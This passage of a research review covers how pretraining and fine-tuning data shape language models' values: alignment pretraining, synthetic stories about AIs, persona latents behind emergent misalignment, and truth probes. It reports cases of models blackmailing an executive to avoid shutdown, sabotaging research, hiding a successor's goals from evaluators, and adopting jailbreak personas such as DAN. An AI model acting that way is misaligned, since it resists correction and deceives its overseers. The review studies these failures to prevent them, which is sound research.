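The last step in the table, a fall of about 12 points, is the closest measure of the tag's own effect. But the researchers also used the tag when generating text, which may account for some of the fall. At each step, they considered several possible continuations, discarded the half after which the model was most likely to produce the tag, and chose the likeliest of the rest. The figures also measure each addition on top of the earlier ones, so they do not show how the tag would affect a model trained only on ordinary web text.

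When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, the rate was about 30%. They conclude that labels need to be present from the start, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' results. But if the standard pretraining also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, their absence would account for part of the gap between 30% and 8%.

Tagging and rewriting leave a model with different material for learning about stance. A tagged speech by Harrow keeps his words, so the model can still learn how such people talk. Maini and colleagues asked for rewritten text in which every sentence would be safe when read alone. Under that rule Harrow could not state his creed, and the model would get no practice at telling his opinions from the novelist's.

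### Who decides what the label says

Nobody can read billions of documents and record what each author meant, so developers usually use another model to judge this. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 10,000 examples, trained a small classifier on such labels, and ran it over the corpus alongside a language model with 7 billion parameters. When the two models disagreed, the researchers kept the higher harm score to miss as little harmful text as possible. A history page would therefore count as harmful if either model misclassified it as propaganda.

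*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) comes closer to separating use from mention. Its classifier, HarmFormer, labels web pages as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without being toxic. On a deliberately difficult test set, HarmFormer had an F1 score of 85%, which combines the share of toxic pages it finds with the share of pages it flags that are toxic. The paper attributes the difficulty to the need to understand a text's intent.

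Even a classifier with a much better score could mislabel many pages. Suppose 1% of a billion pages are toxic, and a classifier flags 85% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 8.5 million toxic pages and 9.9 million harmless ones.

The computation needed to label training text is a smaller obstacle for large models, because it does not grow with the size of the model that trains on the labels. Gao and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters write a short topic for each document, which took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while reading takes about two. If the same 8-billion-parameter model read every token once, it would add about 3% to the computation needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters.

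Accurate labels are harder to get, because the judge needs the same ability that the labels are meant to teach. GPT-4 often mistook rebuttals for the claims they rebutted, and if it had been the judge, its labels would have contained those errors. Labels that are mostly accurate can also mislead a model. If a model learns to rely on labels that are right 95% of the time, as it did in the experiment with aliases, it may accept satire mislabelled as sincere even when the rest of its training text contradicts it.

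## Experiments that add stories and commentary to training data

Researchers can add documents of a known kind, such as novels or machine-written stories about AI, to a corpus instead of labelling the text already in it. They can then compare a model trained with those documents to one trained without them.

### What novels taught a small model

Roland and So trained two copies of BERT on 2 billion words each. One copy trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than predicting the next word.

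On Wikipedia articles that neither copy had trained on, the Wikipedia copy correctly predicted 65% of the hidden words and the mixed copy 63%. But the mixed copy did better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "know", "want", "asks" and "would". Pronouns refer to people the text has already introduced, so Roland and So conclude that training on novels helped the model track who is who across a passage. The mixed copy did worse on names, and "michelle" and "ronnie" were among the five words on which it fell furthest behind. It also did better on "wouldn't", which appeared in the test articles only inside quotation marks, so training on novels helped the model predict quoted speech in an encyclopedia.

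On passages from unseen novels, the mixed copy predicted 66% of the hidden words correctly and the Wikipedia copy 54%. The average gain was 1.03 bits per word, so the probability of the correct word roughly doubled. Roland and So then looked at the passage with the largest gain from each of fifty authors. Every one had several characters talking to, thinking about or touching one another, and often one character was working out what another wanted. In a romance, for example, a woman in a hospital bed notices a man clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue.

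A model needs this kind of skill to separate Lord Harrow's opinions from those of the doctor who opposes him. The comparison is also well controlled, because the two copies differ only in the source of a quarter of their text. But without a third copy trained on 500 million words of forum threads or interviews, nobody can tell whether the model needed fiction or just conversation. BERT, unlike a next-word predictor, can also interpret a statement using a frame that comes after it. Today's large models train on thousands of times as much text, which may include plenty of pronouns and dialogue even without novels.

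### Documents about how AI systems behave

BERT has no assistant persona, so the experiment could not test whether the novels changed an assistant's values. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used larger models that can answer questions about what they would do. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI systems.

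For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offer it two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor serve the developers' goals, or make it serve the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The second action counts as misaligned.

The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. The AI takes the aligned action in the positive documents and the misaligned action in the negative ones. The documents take the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the models wrote no documents for them.

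One model trained on the positive documents and another on the negative ones, which in each case made up about 1% of the training text. Other models trained on such documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were documents. For a further model, the researchers added nothing and removed most text about AI. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after fine-tuning as an assistant |
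|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Negative documents only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Positive documents only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Before fine-tuning, the prompt described each model only as an AI. The last column comes from a test in which the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

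The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The rise to 51% after training on negative documents is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned to expect bad conduct from AIs, and there was no such rise on the textbook questions. The models that trained on negative documents at the end are much better evidence, because they chose the misaligned action about 70% of the time on both sets of questions.

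The positive documents had a large effect, even on questions for which no documents had been written. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and then rejects it, so the model trained on many mentions of bad conduct and still learned to avoid it. This worked much better than the notices of falsehood in *Believe It or Not*. Perhaps this is because a story about a choice includes what the AI finally does, and a model has to learn that to predict the ending.

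### Whether fiction and nonfiction had different effects

The main experiments by Tice and colleagues mixed the science fiction and film plots with the papers and news articles, so they do not show how much each contributed. In a smaller test, the researchers added only stories, during the last tenth or so of pretraining. They used two collections:

- 5,219 rewritten public-domain works, including *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. They averaged about 169,000 tokens each.
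- 28,872 stories, averaging about 12,000 tokens, about a virtuous character identified only by a special token. The researchers based its conduct on a list of principles.

Neither collection reduced misaligned answers nearly as much as the mixed documents did. The model trained on stories about the virtuous character did choose misaligned actions somewhat less often than the model trained on ordinary web text when the prompt told it that it was that character.

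This does not show that models learn less from fiction, because the mixed documents described the same dilemmas as the questions, while most of the stories were about other things. The stories also used many tokens for plot and scenery, and the AI was often a minor character. Isolating the effect of fiction would require comparing the film plots with the news articles about the same dilemmas.

### Openly fictional stories about admirable AIs

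Anthropic had more success with stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in an invented scenario. In it, a model handles a company's email on its own and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4 models, sometimes tried to blackmail the executive.

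The researchers suspected a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model could not take actions of its own. They thought that outside such chats, the model might treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as it expected an AI in that story to behave. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high when it was called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped one character, Claude, and had less effect on other AIs the model could play.

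The researchers used synthetic document training, which uses machine-written text in the style of pretraining data, to change what the model expected of AIs in general. A pretrained model wrote stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were clearly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other tests. After training on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats, a model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained only on the chats.

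The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a larger set of documents that combined stories with invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, so the drop measures their joint effect. To isolate the effect of stories, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 of them, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents. Blackmail and similar misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. But the stories also made the training set larger, and the blackmail rate tended to fall as the number of tokens grew.

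These results show that the label "fiction" does not stop a model from taking on a character's values. Here the developers wanted this to happen. The results do not show that Lord Harrow's speeches would have a similar effect, because the AIs in these stories are admirable and the stories present them that way. Kutasov and colleagues did not test stories in which an AI behaves badly and the narrator condemns it.

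Stories can also give reasons for a character's behavior that the behavior alone doesn't show. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up a chance to misbehave. This lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Nardo's argument about Bob suggests one reason for the difference, since a secret rebel would also behave well while others are watching. A secret rebel could fake the explanation too. But a story's narrator can report what a character privately thinks, which is much harder to reconcile with the character being a secret rebel.

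The instructions for writing the documents allowed criticism of the constitution, but required any quotation from Claude or another real AI to comply with it. The stated reason was that models might otherwise learn "that this is how they behave". A news report could therefore condemn something Claude had said in violation of the constitution, but could not quote it. Kutasov and colleagues do not report testing whether such quotations do any harm.

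The model also learned things about Claude that it did not fully apply to itself. It answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Models trained on Sam's thoughts had a similar gap.

### The claim that science fiction caused the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, but neither the name test nor the stories show where those expectations came from. The name test suggests that the model behaved differently when the scenario detached it from the Claude character, and the stories show that new text about AIs can improve its conduct.

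The model could plausibly also have learned the blackmail from news reports, forum threads and research papers that discuss AIs deceiving people or resisting being shut down. It could even have learned it from stories without any AI in them, since a cornered human character in a thriller may well use a compromising secret. In that case, fiction would still be the source, but removing only science fiction would not help.

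The stories may also have worked without correcting any expectation about AI. The comparison model skipped the stage with the added documents instead of training on substitute text, such as stories about kind doctors or neutral descriptions of robots. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

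A direct test would remove science fiction from the pretraining corpus, leave nonfiction about AI in place, and measure the blackmail rate. Kutasov and colleagues did not do this. Tice and colleagues came closest. They removed about 9% of their pretraining documents, and misaligned answers fell from 45% to 31%. But their filter removed documents that mentioned OpenAI or large language models as well as those that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, two villainous computers from films. It also removed any document that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". Its most frequent triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning". One passage it flagged is mostly a podcast host advertising a course on networking.

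The drop therefore cannot be attributed to science fiction, but science fiction's small share of the corpus does not rule it out as a cause. All creative writing made up only 1.9% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, but the positive documents had a large effect at about 1%.

### How much survives later training

Tice and colleagues also tested whether the effects of added documents last by fine-tuning their models on about 2 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model with positive documents throughout still chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the rate for the model with positive documents was 13%.

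The positive documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. After further fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, every model tested gave broadly malicious answers, regardless of its earlier training data.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tried the same kind of document on a stronger model, and most of the benefit disappeared. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 positive documents, another on 230,000 negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

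On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversational tests, the positive and negative copies usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy with no added documents. The positive copy was less likely to blackmail, while the negative copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. The three copies were indistinguishable on average when they carried out tasks on their own.

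OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making the subject of AI misconduct more prominent, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If documents about bad AIs can also improve a model, then the improvement Anthropic found after training on stories about good AIs does not prove that the model imitated the AIs in those stories.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But they used training tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which OpenAI's researchers deliberately left out. The two studies also used different documents, so their results do not contradict each other.

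### Stress tests with an invented world

Good conduct in fine-tuning data often fits more than one motive, and added documents might influence which one the model adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a blog post about the method of that name, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents they trained on beforehand.

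Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust this is. They invented a sea-trading world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs. Some documents described clerks who follow a charter, which has rules about qualifications and whose turn it is but never mentions cost. Others described clerks who maximise profit. They trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, each on 190 million tokens from one set of documents. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

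When the two motives later called for different choices, the copy trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents determined what each copy learned from identical examples. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk put profit above the charter, the charter copy followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse change reduced how often the profit copy chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

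The 2% figure makes the documents seem weaker than they were, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives and so were no evidence for either. All 164 examples that could distinguish the motives contradicted the documents. Suppose a clerk who follows the charter would make the profitable choice by mistake one time in ten, and a clerk who seeks profit would make it nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the profit-seeker by nine. Five examples multiply the odds by 59,049, so a reader who updated this way would have changed her mind long before the 164th.

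The result is still a concern for developers, because they cannot check every example in a large fine-tuning set. Each copy also followed its original motive less often than before when 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both.

The change was also hard to see in conversation. The charter copy trained on the 164 conflicting examples still discussed the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the copy that hadn't trained on them. Another experiment used reinforcement learning on a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model often considered the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting phrases from it, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A test that relied on what these models said about their values would have missed the difference in their behavior.

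Baines and colleagues also tested whether models can learn rules from documents when fine-tuning never demonstrates those rules. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Training on documents about the whole charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following those two clauses from 19% to 53%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing clerks applying them. A model may therefore learn more from a story in which an AI keeps a promise than from an essay that praises keeping promises, although the researchers did not compare the two.

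A similar result came from an experiment with an invented programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the demonstrated rules more often but the undemonstrated ones less often.

The researchers mostly ran each version of the experiment once, on a few families of models, and their main setting is much simpler than real work. They caution that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones used in the experiments. Following an arbitrary charter about shipping crews may also differ from holding a moral value, which pretraining has already linked to much other text.

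### Toxic text in pretraining

Like OpenAI's negative copy, some other models seem to have benefited from examples of bad conduct. Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on varying mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic training text made the pretrained models write more toxic text, but it also made toxicity easier to remove afterwards because the models represented it more separately from other things. After the researchers applied methods for reducing toxicity, models trained on some toxic text balanced low toxicity and general ability better than models trained only on clean text.

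Tice and colleagues suggest that this could explain an odd result in their study. Before fine-tuning, the model trained with negative documents throughout gave misaligned answers 51% of the time, the highest rate of their four main models. After fine-tuning, its rate was 21%, well below the ordinary model's 34%. It may have learned to recognise misconduct so well that the safety examples were enough to suppress it. But the models that trained on negative documents only at the end remained worse than the ordinary model after fine-tuning, so negative text does not always help. The researchers also ran each version only once, so the result could be due to chance.

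If the benefit is real, it supports keeping some ugly text in a corpus, as do the results of Maini and colleagues. But toxicity is largely a matter of tone and wording, so a direction that separates rude text from polite text would not help a developer suppress the pamphleteer's politely worded creed.

### Comparing frames during pretraining

None of these experiments presents the same statements as endorsed, quoted and fictional during pretraining while keeping everything else the same. Roland and So changed the source of the text, which also changed its subject and style. Tice and colleagues changed what the AI did and kept the same mixture of fiction and nonfiction. Kutasov and colleagues compared different kinds of document, but the content also differed. The experiments with Sam's thoughts keep the sentences the same, but they use brief fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

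The documents by Tice and colleagues would be a useful starting point because they include several genres written about the same dilemmas. A researcher could train one model on the film plots and another on the news articles, keeping the number of tokens, the dilemmas and the actions the same. Comparing endorsement with condemnation would require new versions of the documents. For example, an AI could refuse to be switched off in every document, while the author approves in one set and objects in another.

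The stories and commentary would have to express disapproval in several ways, because models may not learn equally well from all of them. Baines and colleagues cite *Negation Neglect* (2026), by Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, as evidence that models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations. A sentence such as "the AI was wrong to refuse" might therefore affect a model differently from a plot in which the refusal leads to disaster.

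Such a study need not take much processor time. Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of it for 550 billion tokens, but adding documents in an extra billion tokens at the end also had large effects. If processor time scales with the number of tokens, this last step would take about 36 hours per model once a pretrained model was available. The researcher could then fine-tune every model in the same way and test the default persona on subjects that none of the documents mention.

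## What is represented inside models when a character speaks

Fine-tuning experiments show what a model writes after training on a character's words, but not what it computes while writing. Two models could produce the same cruel sentence even if only one represented it internally as a villain's line. Researchers look for such differences with sparse autoencoders, which find patterns that nobody specified beforehand, and with truth probes, which test for one chosen pattern.

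### How researchers find and change a latent

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, and the next layer takes these lists as input. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because models use combinations of numbers to record far more distinctions than the list has entries.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break these lists into more meaningful parts. It approximates the list h for a token as a sum:

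h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a constant list, and each d is a list of the same length, which we can picture as a direction. The number a in front of each d measures how strongly that direction is present at this token. Training brings the sum as close to h as possible while letting only a few of the a's differ from zero at once. Each direction is a latent, and it is active wherever its a is above zero. Researchers work out what a latent stands for only after training, by reading the texts on which it is most active. If a latent were active throughout Lord Harrow's speeches and those of other fictional tyrants, they might label it "tyrant speaking".

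To find out whether a latent affects what the model writes, researchers steer with it, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the list at every token:

h′ = h + α × dᵢ

A positive α makes the later layers work as if the latent were more active than it was, while a negative α suppresses the latent. If α is too large, the model writes nonsense, so researchers usually choose the strongest setting that keeps most answers coherent.

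### Latents for villains and sarcasm

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used these methods at OpenAI to study emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, of which only 64 could be active at any token. They trained it using the pretrained version of the model and text like its pretraining data, so the latents describe distinctions the model learned before it became an assistant.

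They then compared GPT-4o with nine misaligned copies. One had trained on insecure code, and each of the others on obviously wrong advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The researchers ran 44 questions through the models and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength, took the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, and adjusted the strength for each so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. That left ten latents with the strongest effect:

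| Latent | Text on which it is most active |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters |
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of deliberately bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire | Reports of what someone said sarcastically |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by characters |
| "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction |
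| Miscellaneous fiction and narration | Text of mixed genres |
| Understatement | Stories that play down something serious |
| Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

All ten concern manners of speaking and kinds of text, not code, medicine or any other subject of the training data. Most are active over long stretches of a document and aren't tied to particular words, so they behave more like markers of the frame than detectors of offensive terms.

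The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect. The passages on which it is most active include a transcript of two Second World War airmen laughing about firing into mansions. They also include a news article about the Ernies, mock awards for sexist remarks, which quotes a slogan that makes light of rape. The article's writer was reporting a slogan that the awards condemn, so the latent seems to mark the kind of person whose voice appears in the text, whether or not the author agrees with that person.

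The sarcastic advice latent is active on a parody of a yoga lesson, in which the reader summons feelings of self-loathing and crashes to the mat, and on a mock guide for executives who want a hostile workplace. The columnist's remark about the boathouse is in the same tradition. But the top examples are broad comedy or passages that use the word "sarcastic", so they do not show that the latent would be active on deadpan satire such as *A Modest Proposal*.

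The toxic persona latent is also active when users try to change the assistant's character. Wang and colleagues tested it on 15,000 jailbreak prompts, some of which describe a rule-breaking persona for the model to adopt. The latent's peak activity was higher on these persona prompts than on ordinary requests in 96% of comparisons, and higher than on other jailbreak prompts, such as those that claim to be for historical research, in 93%.

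### What happens when the latents change

Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it answer like a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned models suppressed their misaligned answers.

Different latents produced different misconduct. The toxic persona latent led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, while the sarcasm and satire latent produced factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of faults, which no single latent reproduced.

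Wang and colleagues also tested why fine-tuning raises the toxic persona latent. They steered the original GPT-4o with it and measured how well the model then predicted each training set. Steering made every set of wrong advice easier to predict and almost every set of correct advice harder. Training on wrong advice can therefore reduce the model's error simply by making this latent more active, which also makes the model more likely to say other things that such a character would say. This is close to what Marks and colleagues' account predicts.

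It also resembles the example of the burning pan, where each bad reply raised the weights of both the villain and the sarcastic adviser. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in two of the sarcasm latents and gave more absurd answers, while models trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in the understatement latent. This fits the example, since a joker is more likely than a fraudster to claim that nobody should ever see a doctor. The comparison between datasets is only suggestive, because it used one training run for each.

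The toxic persona latent changed before the behaviour did. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. When 5% of the examples were bad, the latent was already substantially more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A developer who monitored the latent could have noticed the problem well before an ordinary test revealed it.

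The internal change can also remain after the misbehaviour stops. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to stop nearly all the misaligned answers of a model previously trained on insecure code. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, but the latent stayed above its original level. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar by looking at behaviour alone, when models that passed the usual questions misbehaved again after the right cue.

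### Which voice the assistant takes on

GPT-4o had latents for sarcastic advice and for the speech of bad characters before fine-tuning, and those latents became more active when it started to misbehave. This suggests that the model could already recognise these voices and that fine-tuning made it use one or more of them when responding as the assistant. If so, the fault would lie in which voice the assistant takes on, rather than in the model mistaking a satirist's recommendations for sincere ones.

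The written reasoning of another model supports this interpretation. Wang and colleagues trained versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. These versions sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy persona", AntiGPT or DAN, while the original model more often wrote that it was answering as ChatGPT. A model that names DAN in its reasoning has kept some distinction between DAN and ChatGPT, even if it then answers as DAN.

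The assistant's answer lacks the frame that lets readers of the mock guide to hostile workplaces recognize it as a joke. A user who asks for help with a hangover and gets advice in the same voice therefore has no reason to suspect one.

The experiments do not measure how well GPT-4o separates stating a view from endorsing it in general. Wang and colleagues started from misaligned models and looked for latents that could explain them, so they had no reason to present the same sentence in several contexts. If the toxic persona latent were equally active on "The weak exist to serve the strong" in the pamphlet, the history and the novel, the latent would represent what sort of person says such things, and some other signal would have to represent whether the author agrees.

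### Reading about villains and answering as one

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of this work on four open models, then looked for what kind of text the latents came from. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice raised latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and lowered latents for refusing requests, showing empathy and speaking as an assistant.

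Of the 126 latents chosen for steering, 25 could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, is active on attempts to switch an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most effective fine-tuning. Latents picked at random almost never had such an effect. Steering could also repair misaligned models. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening a latent for claims to be an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%, so strengthening the assistant character can work about as well as suppressing a villainous one.

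Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models to see what activates the harmful latents. The pages that activated them most included descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and opinionated blog posts about politics. Latents for sarcasm were active on pages that shared a mocking tone but covered very different subjects. The developers of these models have not published their training data, so the pages show only the kind of text the latents could have come from.

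Training on such pages did not reliably make the models malicious. For three of the latents, the researchers selected up to 1,000 human-written pages, had a model write a matching request for each, and trained the assistant to answer with the page. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers, using each page only as a starting point. Training on these produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with under 10% incoherent. With the same model and settings, new questions and answers based on random pages produced 4.0% misaligned answers, so the villainous content contributed as well as the format.

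Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a character from pretraining to the assistant's role and doesn't have to create a new one. If so, villains' speech in a corpus would do harm only if later training put the assistant in the speaker's role, as with the Terminator. The comparison is imperfect, though, because web pages make strange answers to a user's question, and incoherence could have hidden some misalignment. The researchers also could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in their tests with human-written answers, which made models incoherent but activated the toxic persona latent fairly weakly.

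These results also limit what a developer can conclude from a latent. Training on raw pages raised the latent in 21 of 23 cases, sometimes only slightly, but did not reliably produce coherent misalignment. A monitor that tracks only these latents could therefore raise false alarms.

### Whether misaligned models lose track of characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently. They call this damage persona-model collapse. A model that had only chosen the wrong character would still have that ability.

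The study compared four models before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code. Each version played 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. In each role, it answered 30 moral questions ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. The answers also became less stable after training on insecure code, with a measure of how well a character's answers agreed with one another falling by 75% on average across the four models. It fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. A character's unstable answers mostly varied by one point after secure code, but often by two or more after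 insecure code. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably, so the models had not simply become less capable.

The strongest objection to the persona account comes from the models' answers when they played no character. The questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Most of the models trained on insecure code rated all five highly. Costa and Vicente then had three of the original models play eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist, a vengeful prison guard and a cult leader's deputy. These characters scored low on care and fairness, and none matched the profile of the corresponding misaligned model.

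A mixture of the assistant and such a villain would not reproduce it either. Suppose the assistant averages 4.5 on care and 2.5 on authority, while the villain averages 1 and 5. For the mixture to average 4 on authority, the villain would have to give 60% of the answers. The average for care would then fall to 2.4, but it stayed high in the misaligned models.

This rules out a simple switch to one of these eight characters, or a blend of one with the assistant. It is weaker evidence about other characters, because all eight are sincere bullies and fanatics, while most of the latents that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm or fiction. A sarcastic adviser might well give top marks to everything. So might a villain who wants to look virtuous, which is the problem Nardo raised about Bob. Or the models may simply have drifted towards answering 5 whatever the question, which would count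 as damage but might have little to do with characters.

Costa and Vicente also looked for collapse in the internal activity of Qwen3-235B. They recorded its list of numbers after each of 1,000 prompts that assign a character, and measured how many directions the differences between characters occupy. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the measure is:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The measure is 4 for four directions with equal variance and drops to about 1.6 if one of them has ten times the variance of the others. It would not change if every character moved the same distance in an evil direction, so it can detect damage other than a simple shift. Separate work on the "assistant axis", a direction that tracks how strongly a model speaks as its default persona, studies such shifts. At the last layer, the measure fell 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points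 more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point. This is evidence of some blurring near the output, but it comes from one model and one training run for each kind of code.

The persona account better explains why misaligned models sound like villains. A general loss of distinctions between characters would not explain why adding one latent makes a healthy model malicious, or why subtracting it restores a misaligned one. It would also be surprising if 120 examples of secure code restored those distinctions, although nobody seems to have given the questionnaire to a model repaired this way. Collapse better explains why answers become extreme and unstable. One result from Vetter and colleagues suggests that the two occur together, since steering removed most of the misaligned answers from their models but left the incoherent ones. Costa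 and Vicente also think both can happen at once. They suggest fine-tuning on harmful data while penalising any change in how the model plays its characters. If the assistant still became malicious, the change of character would not depend on collapse.

The answer matters for villains' speech in training data because fine-tuning that blurs the characters may make the model worse at keeping Harrow's opinions out of everyone else's lines, including those of the doctor who opposes him. If fine-tuning only puts the wrong character in the assistant's place, the model can still distinguish Harrow's opinions from those of other characters.

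Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to the persona account on other grounds. They found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on questions that produce internal activity in the original model similar to that produced by the training data. They found no such trend when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona, which is hard to dispute because such models still answer most ordinary questions normally. But the results are consistent with a weaker version of the persona account. An evil prompt is present in every conversation, so there is no reason to expect its effect to weaken as questions become less like the training data. A character learned from examples could appear mainly in conversations that resemble those examples, as it did when GPT-4o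 had been trained on poisonous fish recipes.

### Whether a model believes what its character says

A character's factual claims allow a different kind of test, because researchers can check whether the model treats them as true internally. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for their 15 historical personas using truth probes. They took the list of numbers h at the last token of a statement and computed a score:

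score = w · h + c

They chose the weights w and the constant c so that the score separated 800 true statements from 800 false ones. They then rescaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light, and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since all of these are false today, a difference between the two groups would reflect the persona's opinions and not the facts. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training:

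| Training | Rise in probe score | Stands by a false claim when challenged | Reasons from it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
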